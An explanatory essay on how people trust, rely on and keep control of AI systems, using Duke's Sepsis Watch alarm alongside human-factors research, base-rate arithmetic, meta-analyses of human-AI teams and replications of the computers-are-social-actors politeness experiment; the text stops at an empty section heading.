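# Human trust in and control of AI systems: what social psychology and anthropology contribute

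## Trust, reliance and control: the terms and the disciplines

Researchers who study human trust in AI systems want to know when people will depend on a machine that may be wrong, what they do with its output, and whether they can still correct or stop the machine. The machines range from autopilots and medical warning systems to chatbots and robots. Most of this research comes from human factors, social psychology, human-robot interaction and digital anthropology, which share only some of their terms. Researchers use "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an action, so two studies of trust may have examined different things.

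### A hospital alarm

The terms are easier to follow with one machine as an example. Sepsis is the body's extreme reaction to an infection. It can develop within hours, damage organs and kill. No single test confirms it, and experts who review the same patient's file often disagree about whether the patient has it.

In the late 2010s, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, an alarm for sepsis. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who belonged to the team that built and evaluated the alarm, describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Every hour, a deep learning model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from past patients' records, computes a new risk score for each adult patient. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the scores on a tablet. When a patient is flagged as high-risk or already septic, the nurse telephones the emergency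 physician responsible for that patient. The nurse may not diagnose or treat, so the decision belongs to the physician, who does not see the tablet. If the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment, the nurse tracks the treatment on the tablet until it is complete.

The team included the telephone call so that a person would screen the warnings first. An earlier warning system at the same hospital had worn the staff out with pop-ups, most of which they cancelled. The model's scores come without explanations, and the team made no deliberate effort to supply any.

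### What "trust" means

The definition of trust that psychologists borrow most often comes from management research and concerns two people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which distinguishes trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the reaction but will not risk bringing any.

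Three perceived qualities of the other party increase this willingness. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Weakness in any one of the three qualities can undermine trust even when the other two are strong. For example, a mentor may be skilled and honest but feel no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to them. Because ability is specific to a domain, Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must also specify what they are trusted to do.

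These ideas may not carry over to machines as readily as the borrowing suggests. The 1995 definition covers only a party that the trusting person perceives as acting with a will of its own. Under this definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar objection from some philosophers, that genuine trust requires a partner capable of goodwill or of honouring a commitment. On their view, a machine is capable of neither, so people can rely on it only as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues concede that the philosophers may be right, but reply that people may still treat machines as social partners. They cite a preprint whose participants found "I trust the AI" natural to say and "I trust the moon" odd. This evidence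 concerns how people talk and think, so it gives psychologists something real to study but does not refute the philosophers.

Engineers took a shorter way round. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review that appeared in the journal *Human Factors* in 2004, dropped the requirement of a will. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or an automatic system. They also translated the three qualities:

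- Ability becomes performance: what the machine does and how reliably. For the alarm, this means how often its warnings are right.
- Integrity becomes process: how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation. Duke's nurses have little to go on here, since nobody can trace how the model reaches a score.
- Benevolence becomes purpose: why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it for that. The Duke team's one-page fact sheet warns against using the alarm in intensive care, because the team never trained or tested it on patients there.

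The last translation changes the meaning more than the other two. A mentor has goodwill of their own, but an alarm's purpose comes from the people who designed it and the hospital that bought it. Trusting a machine in this way therefore means, at least partly, trusting them.

Lee and See also offer a way to order the competing definitions. They use a chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The Duke team defines trust as a belief that the system is appropriate and accurate, which puts it at the start of the chain. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the next step, and Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to act, which corresponds to intention. Most of these researchers could accept a definition of trust as a person's willingness to depend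 on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would harm them, though anthropologists dispute this definition.

### Reliance, trustworthiness and calibration

Reliance, the last step in the chain, is what a person does with a machine's output, such as following it, ignoring it or letting the machine act, regardless of how they feel about it. Trust and reliance often go together, but each can occur without the other.

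Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, an early 2026 report on nurses and hospital software, includes an example of reliance without trust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and says that his colleagues have trouble trusting them. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert. An observer who counted responses would find near-perfect compliance and might mistake it for trust. Mayer and colleagues had described the same pattern between people, noting that an employee may cooperate with a distrusted colleague because a manager enforces the cooperation or because there is no alternative.

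In the opposite case, an experienced nurse has looked into the alarm's record and thinks highly of it, but she recognises every septic patient before it sounds. She trusts the alarm but never relies on it, because she never needs the warning. Mayer and colleagues allow for this, since on their account a person takes a risk only by acting on a willingness to depend on someone. They propose that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so two nurses who trust the alarm equally could behave differently because one has the frailer patient. Lee and See add that an operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

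The same gap appears in experiments. In a cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, or of the people who run it, that would justify trusting it. Some authors, including Mayer and colleagues, use the word for the qualities that a person perceives, while writers on AI ethics usually mean the qualities that the system actually has. Perceived and actual qualities can differ. According to Scientific American, hospitals across the United States adopted a sepsis-prediction model from the records company Epic, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than Epic had claimed in its marketing. (Epic answers that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the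 model, and that it has since released an improved version.) The people who run a system also matter. The sociologist Mito Akiyoshi argues in *Trust in things*, a 2022 review of social science on the subject, that with increasingly autonomous systems it makes no sense to assess the technology apart from the organisation that runs it, because the technology carries out the organisation's purposes.

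Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automatic navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be right on average but fail to distinguish between functions that deserve different levels of trust, which Lee and See call low functional specificity. The Duke team trained its model to recognise a patient's first episode of sepsis and warned that its accuracy on later episodes needed further evaluation. A nurse who trusts the model's alarm equally for first and later episodes is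 making this mistake.

People need more than well-calibrated trust to decide what to do. Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person follows a system that is right and overrides it when it is wrong, but at the bedside nobody yet knows whether it is right. Only about one in five of the patients Duke's alarm marks as high-risk has sepsis, so a well-calibrated nurse expects most of her phone calls to be about patients who don't have it. She should probably make them anyway, because a missed case can kill and a call takes a few minutes.

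### Three senses of control

"Control" causes as much confusion as "trust", for a similar reason. People use it to mean the power to intervene, actual influence on the outcome, or the feeling of being in charge.

A case from Nevada shows the difference between power and influence. Adam Hart, a nurse helping out in an emergency department, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. Protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told him to start them. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing and that the fluid could end up in her lungs. He objected, the charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and changed the treatment. Scientific American reports that the physician switched to a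 drug that raises blood pressure, while the Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital declined to discuss the case, so the story rests on Hart's account.

Hart could refuse to carry out the order himself, but he could not change it. If no physician had been within earshot, the charge nurse could have given the task to someone else. His refusal influenced the outcome only through another person's authority.

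At Duke, power and influence sit with different people by design. The emergency physician has the final say over treatment but hears only about patients whom the model has flagged and the nurse has telephoned about, so the model and the nurse have already shaped the decision. The nurse has no authority to diagnose but has a good deal of influence. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's ethnographic study of the same alarm, describes how the nurses managed the professional hierarchy and did emotional labour to convey risk scores to doctors effectively. Neither the physician nor the nurse had the power to switch the whole system off. Sendak and colleagues report that the clinical team discussed doing so if patients' care did not improve.

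Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for a person's feeling that they are causing what happens. Someone may have a strong sense of agency while pressing a button that is wired to nothing, and the feeling can also fade while a person's formal power stays the same. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment on simulated drone strikes in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI assisted them than when they decided alone. This is only indirect evidence about the sense of agency, because people can feel responsible for something without feeling that they caused it, as a parent may for a child's act.

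### Four disciplines and what each would ask about the alarm

Human factors is the branch of engineering and applied psychology that studies how people work with machines. It developed around aircraft cockpits in the 1940s. In 1975 the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with one another, and laboratory studies of trust followed in the late 1980s and 1990s. Researchers typically seat participants at a simulated control panel, make the automation fail occasionally, and record when participants switch it off and which failures they catch. The field produces performance figures, models of the operator and advice to designers. For the sepsis alarm, a human factors engineer would ask how accurate it is and when staff should follow it.

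Social psychologists study how people judge and influence one another, and they were measuring trust between people by questionnaire in the 1960s. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and others began to run social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. Lee and See describe work in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while software that said "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. Researchers usually vary one feature, hold the rest constant, and compare what participants report or choose. They publish experiments, questionnaire scales and, once enough studies exist, statistical summaries of them. A psychologist would take two equally accurate alarms and ask why a nurse follows one more often.

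Human-robot interaction is the study of how people behave with physical robots. It drew on robotics, computer science and psychology, and has had its own major annual conference since 2006. Its researchers stage encounters in a laboratory or put a robot to work in a public place, then record how close people stand, where they look and whether they follow the robot's instructions. They publish largely in conference proceedings, often with a description of the robot they built. For the alarm, they ask what changes when a moving, speaking machine gives the warning. Hospitals already use AI agents that speak but have no body. At Mount Sinai in New York, an agent named Sofiya telephones heart patients before a procedure in what the hospital calls a "soft-spoken, calming" voice. Life-size cutouts of a woman in scrubs advertise it.

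Digital anthropologists study digital technology as part of everyday life, mostly through ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time observing and taking part in people's ordinary activities and then writes an interpretive account of them. Lucy Suchman and Diana Forsythe did early work of this kind on the intelligent machines of the 1980s. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the Duke alarm while the team was still preparing to launch it. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the hospital. It quotes staff and records observations, such as that managers found statistics convincing while clinicians on the ward were more persuaded by the stories of particular patients. Sendak and her other collaborators on the later paper supplied a different kind of evidence, which included measures of the model's accuracy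 and a clinical trial whose outcomes they had registered in advance.

An anthropologist asks who must call whom when the alarm sounds, and who is held responsible if it is ignored. Hospitals arrange the calls differently. The Colorado Sun reports that sepsis alerts at UCHealth in Colorado go first to intensive care nurses in an office building, who may each be watching as many as 500 patients and can check a patient's chart and look into the room through a camera. Responsibility is harder to establish. Sendak and colleagues concentrated on how the alarm's designers and managers could be held to account, and noted that law and custom already hold individual clinicians responsible for clinical decisions. A physician is therefore responsible for her decision whether she dismisses the nurse's call or acts on it.

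## The engineering view: trust should match reliability

Before anyone argues about responsibility, a human factors engineer wants to know how well the nurse, the physician and the alarm worked as one system: how many septic patients got treatment in time, how many other patients got treatment they didn't need, and how much staff time was used. Trust matters because it affects what the nurse and the physician do.

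The main argument for working this way is that parts that work well separately can work badly together. An alarm may perform well on stored patient records and still achieve little on a ward where the staff cancel most of its warnings, as Duke's staff did with the earlier pop-ups. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions a study in which a system performed worse when a computer aided the operator. The operator still made the decisions and had the extra work of checking the computer. Testing the computer and the operator separately could not have revealed this problem.

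Measuring the whole system also makes it easier to test the complaint that people trust machines too much or too little. An engineer can say that people trust a machine too much if they would get better results by relying on it less, and can then check whether they would. Under this approach, the engineer also looks at the display before blaming a competent crew that keeps missing a warning.

### Dividing the work

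The approach took shape in aviation. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, collected the views of ten psychologists for the American board developing air traffic control. Psychologists had spent much of the century selecting and training workers to suit existing equipment. In the foreword, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, stated the opposite principle, that "machines should be made for men". He wanted engineers to evaluate every link between person and machine, and the system as a whole, by its contribution to safety and efficiency. He conceded that finding adequate measures of safety and efficiency was a central difficulty.

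Engineers remember the report for a list that later writers nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In it, people are better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at speed, force, repetitive work, computation and doing many things at once. The designer's job is then to give each task to whichever does it better.

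Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls Fitts' list well out of date, because sensors and computers now surpass people in many of the abilities where Fitts gave people the advantage. Duke's model, for example, is useful because it recognises patterns. The principle of dividing work by ability has lasted better. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, a 2025 experiment, people shared a physical task with a robot, with each partner controlling either position or force. Participants preferred the division that the list recommends, in which the person guides the position and the robot supplies the force, and found it more useful and satisfying than working unaided. Full automation improved efficiency, and an engineer who measured only that would have chosen it, but participants felt least autonomous and engaged under it and found it least useful.

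A list of this kind assigns each task entirely to the person or to the computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, which a person and a computer control together, and in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* they proposed a scale with steps in between. The version that researchers now usually reproduce has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

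Later researchers apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and call the overall result the degree of automation. At Duke, automation is high for the first two stages and close to zero for treatment. But the scale can understate a machine's influence, as it would for the alert that Adam Hart's charge nurse followed in Nevada.

Many designers favour intermediate levels of automation. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) summarises the argument that full automation can leave operators complacent and less aware of what is going on, while intermediate levels keep them involved enough to deal with a problem quickly. Researchers dispute how far this holds outside the laboratory. Alternatively, the division of work between operator and machine can change during the task, so that the machine takes on more when the operator is overloaded.

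The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to choosing a level of automation at all. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reports their complaint that such lists make design look like saying "abracadabra", as if technology could simply replace a person. This assumption is wrong because automating one task changes the tasks that remain. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), on AI tools for designers, calls it the substitution myth.

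### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge gave the classic account of how automation changes the operator's job. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates every task that can be specified and leaves the rest to the operator. In the process industries, her main subject, the remaining tasks are watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. She argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

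Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may control it like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what state the plant is in. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a failing controller has no time to do this. Something has already gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which the next generation would lack.

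Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions one by one, because the company installed it to make those decisions better or faster than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to see why that judgement should be trusted if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place.

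She suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, and said that designers should build automatic systems that fail obviously. She suspected that operators of the most successful systems would need the most training, because they get the least practice. She also thought the Fitts list was no longer enough, because it ignores how the person and the computer work together and how people keep up their skills and motivation.

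Much of this argument is based on a small number of studies and knowledge of industrial plants. It explains convincingly how supervision can fail but gives little idea of how often it does. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the same criticism to the field's own standard remedies, including training, procedures and further automation.

### Misuse, disuse and the false alarm

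In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's terms for reliance and its failures. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did with their navigation system. Lee and See add the example of the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as the paper mill operators did. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so it is hard to blame either on the operator alone.

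Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alarm sounds for 40 of them and for 95 of the 950 patients who don't have it. The alarm finds 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, but only 40 of its 135 alarms are correct, so a patient for whom it sounds has about a 30% chance of having sepsis.

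Most of the alarms are false because non-septic patients outnumber septic ones by 19 to 1. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same alarm would be right 8 times in 107, or about 7% of the time. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per safe journey will give mostly false warnings.

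Should staff act on an alarm that is wrong 70% of the time? That depends on the cost of each mistake. Call the probability of sepsis *p*. Acting is a mistake if the patient doesn't have sepsis, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing is a mistake if the patient does have it, so its expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

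If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. The alarm's 30% is well above that, and staff should act. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50% and they should not act on the alarm alone. The answer changes where a miss costs about 2.4 times as much as a false alarm. Adding up the costs for all 1,000 patients, with one false alarm as the unit, gives the same result:

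| Policy | Septic patients missed | Patients treated needlessly | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat when the alarm sounds | 10 | 95 | 195 | 105 |
| Treat nobody | 50 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The alarm is equally accurate in both cost columns, but following it cuts the cost by more than half in one and doubles it in the other. Its accuracy alone therefore can't determine how much staff should rely on it. The costs also depend on what staff do in response to the alarm. Duke's response is only a telephone call, while the fluid ordered for Hart's patient might have harmed her whether or not she had sepsis.

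Staff may not respond as the formula recommends. When most alarms are false, people start to ignore them, including the true ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of warnings in aviation, cites earlier work by Robert Sorkin and David Woods showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if false alarms are relatively infrequent. A designer who considered only the harm done by each kind of error might therefore choose a very sensitive alarm to avoid misses, and end up with more of them because the nurses have stopped listening. This is perhaps the best argument for the engineering view. The best setting for the alarm depends on how the staff will react to it, which can only be found by testing the two together.

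### Why a reliance rate is not enough

A convenient way to check whether people rely on a machine appropriately would be to count how often they follow its advice. If the advice is right 80% of the time, perhaps they should follow it 80% of the time.

Suppose advice is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One person follows it in those 80 cases and overrides it in the other 20. Overriding a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, so this person gets all 100 right. A second person also follows the advice in 80 cases but picks them at random. On average, the advice is right in 64 of the cases where they follow it and wrong in 4 of the cases where they override it, so they get 68 right. Someone who always follows the advice gets 80 right.

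The first two people rely on the advice at the same rate, which equals its accuracy, but their scores differ by 32. The second would have scored higher by not thinking about the cases at all. This person lacks something close to what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust rises and falls with what the machine can do. Resolution can be entirely absent even when average trust is perfectly calibrated.

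The example also shows how accurate a person's overrides must be to improve on accepting every answer. Each correct override adds one right answer to the 80, and each mistaken one removes one. Someone who overrides 20 times has to be correct in 10 of them just to match a person who accepts everything. If they chose which answers to override at random, they would be correct in only 4 on average.

### Do people and machines do better together?

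Experiments suggest that people often fall short of this. The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier studies. MIT Sloan's press release for the paper, *Humans and AI* (2024), describes it as the first large-scale meta-analysis on the subject. The meta-analysis covers 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

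Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into Hedges' g, which expresses it in standard deviations, so that they could combine accuracy scores, error rates and quality ratings. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a gain they call "augmentation". If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people working alone. But people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, they found no "synergy", their term for a gain over both.

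The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they analysed, and they suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. This fits the arithmetic of the 100 cases, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and few of the experiments probably tested it directly.

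Combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and seemed to improve it when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, as Fitts would have recommended.

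The headline figure predicts little about any particular hospital or office because results varied enormously between experiments. It also relies on many experiments that scored overall accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. By that measure, staff who ignored the sepsis alarm would make 950 correct decisions in 1,000, and staff who followed it only 895. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for measures that include how serious each kind of error is. They note that it may be worth keeping a person in the process to prevent rare disasters, even if average accuracy falls.

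The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, and they will continue to do so as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

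The results do not show that teamwork has deteriorated since 2024, because the confidence intervals overlap and the loss shrank to 0.20 when the researchers removed outlying experiments. The estimated loss also depends on 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten measured the AI alone, and the rest cannot show whether the person was helping. The review was automated, which is another reason for caution, since the researchers did the human checks themselves and covered only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30 papers. Still, the same pattern in two nearly separate sets of studies is better evidence than either set alone.

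Two of the newer findings bear on design, though neither is strong. Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work, which gives Fitts some support. People also gained more from AI that gave explanations, which the 2024 analysis had not found. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

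Another possible reason for the missing synergy is the design of the experiments. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first meta-analysis, argues that experiments in this field do too little to support learning, for instance through feedback, and so keep people from adapting how they work with the AI. This seems plausible, because people who never find out which of their overrides were mistakes can hardly get better at deciding when to override the AI. If so, the meta-analyses may underestimate what experienced staff could achieve, at least in jobs where they learn how their cases turned out.

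### What the figures leave out

All this work relies on task outcomes, error rates and response times, which are useful for comparing two designs but don't explain well why people behave as they do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. In a log of the controls, this would look like disuse. She connects it with what skill means to the operators. Those who stay in practice know that they can take over, and without that the job is both boring and responsible. An engineer who saw only the log might redesign the display or retrain the operators, and neither would help much. One reviewer of the 1951 report had already warned the field against relying exclusively on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

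In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that researchers there, like those in human factors, often favoured technical precision over social considerations. They add that what counts as trustworthy depends partly on who has the power to define it.

In the alarm example, that power lies in the cost ratio. Somebody has to decide that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm before the formula can be used, and the formula doesn't help with that decision. A nurse who makes 95 unnecessary calls, a patient who may die of an untreated infection and a hospital that may have to pay for both would probably choose different ratios. They could therefore disagree about whether the nurse relies on the alarm too much.

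## The social-psychological view: people respond to machines partly as they do to people

Even after a hospital has decided how serious each kind of mistake is, nurses may follow one alarm more often than another that is just as accurate. Social psychologists look for the cause among the things that make people trust one another, such as a friendly manner, praise, or knowing they will have to justify what they did.

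Suppose a hospital gives its alarm a name and a warm voice, and nurses on the wards that adopt it respond to more of its warnings. The voice may be the reason, but the most enthusiastic wards may also have volunteered first, or the hospital may have installed a better model in the same week. An experimenter can deal with all such alternatives by tossing a coin to decide whether each nurse hears a warm voice or a flat one, and giving everyone the same warnings, with the same errors.

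Each nurse has two possible response rates, *Y*(warm) and *Y*(flat), and researchers only ever see one of them. They want the average of *Y*(warm) − *Y*(flat) across all the nurses. Because a coin decided who heard which voice, each group is a random sample of the whole, so

average effect ≈ mean response with the warm voice − mean response with the flat voice.

Assigning people to groups by coin flip balances the groups, on average, for experience, tiredness and any trait nobody thought to measure. The remaining error comes from chance differences between the groups, which shrink as the groups grow.

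Holding accuracy fixed also lets a psychologist show that some trust is misplaced without first settling how much trust would be right. If people trust one of two equally reliable machines more than the other, their trust in at least one of them doesn't match its reliability.

Because of the coin toss, we know that the warm voice made the difference, but not why. Nurses may have liked it or taken it as a sign of newer software. Testing these explanations takes more experiments, and AI researchers often run none. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, 2025) cites findings that fewer than 1% of studies of explainable AI, which aims to make a model's outputs understandable, include any users.

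### Are people polite to computers?

People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person is the one asking. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of their own book, which a reader would probably describe more politely to one of them on the telephone than to somebody else. In 1994 Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber tested whether people show a computer the same courtesy. This became the best-known experiment of the "computers are social actors" research programme.

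Thirty Stanford undergraduates, all experienced computer users, took part. A desktop computer showed each of them 20 facts about American life, such as that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date, and asked how much they already knew about each. According to the instructions, the computer was choosing facts to suit the student from a stock of 1,000, but everyone saw the same 20. The students then took a 12-question test with no objectively correct answers. The computer marked everyone right on the same eight questions and displayed praise for its own teaching, which made the polite response obvious. Finally, the students rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer in a different room, and a third on paper.

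*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes a study in which students who rated a computer on that same computer scored it higher than those who answered on another one. The average ratings were 5.6 and 4.5, a gap of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The researchers had made the machine as impersonal as they could, with no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". Ratings given on the same computer also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies, because honest opinions tend to differ more. A second study found the same pattern in another 30 people, using computers that spoke.

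Participants in these experiments insisted that they had not been polite to a machine, but their behavior showed that they had. This is a good reason to use experiments, since asking people directly would have produced the wrong answer.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed this and related work and concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning that a cue such as language triggers a habit before the person considers whether it fits. People also applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favours to them. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of software that coaches its users, lists similar results, such as users cooperating better with a computer when the experimenters put both on the "blue team".

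Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that people anthropomorphize computers, meaning that they attribute human traits such as intentions or feelings to them. They argued that anthropomorphism requires believing that the computer has these traits, which their participants did not believe. Reeves and Nass proposed an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so the brain reacts automatically to anything that seems to behave socially. They claimed that every group they had tested reacted this way, regardless of age or knowledge. If so, thirty years of practice with computers should not change the reaction.

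### The replication

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She used the published scripts but left out the paper questionnaire. Her 132 participants were 23 years old on average.

| | Original, same computer | Original, different computer | Replication, same computer | Replication, different computer |
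|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of the answers | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The difference in ratings was −0.03 standard deviations. With groups of 74 and 58, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out an effect anywhere near the size of the original but not a small one. The original experiment couldn't have measured a small effect either, because with ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A weak effect could have reached significance only if the experiment overestimated it.

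Heyselaar attributes the effect to novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers for email and word processing and had hardly ever seen one behave socially. She notes that other researchers also failed to find the effect with technologies that had become familiar, and that people who chatted with a "friend" chatbot for three weeks liked it less each time. If she is right, today's chatbots will also lose their social effect as people get used to them.

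Her figures fit this explanation less well than they first seem to. The computer was equally new to both of the original groups, so novelty could have caused the difference between them only by making people readier to treat a computer as somebody whose feelings count. If that readiness has disappeared, both groups in 2022 might be expected to answer like the frank group in 1994, at around 4.5. Instead, both gave 5.7, close to the polite group's rating in 1994.

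This result fits a rival explanation that Heyselaar raises. People who are used to cloud services may have assumed that the computer next door was connected to the one that had taught them, and may have been polite on both. The encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors* describes a 2011 study by Hong and Sundar in which people using a cloud service judged the service provider instead of the machine in front of them. Still, comparing ratings across three decades and two countries is weak evidence, and the Dutch participants may just have liked the lesson. Repeating the experiment with two plainly unconnected computers would help to decide between these explanations.

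A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports no social response to computers among people aged 18 to 29 but a continuing one among those aged 43 to 51. The preprint attributes the difference to the young adults' familiarity with computers. That may be right, but researchers can't randomly assign people's ages, and the age groups differ in many ways besides their history with computers.

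### Chatbots, faces and labels

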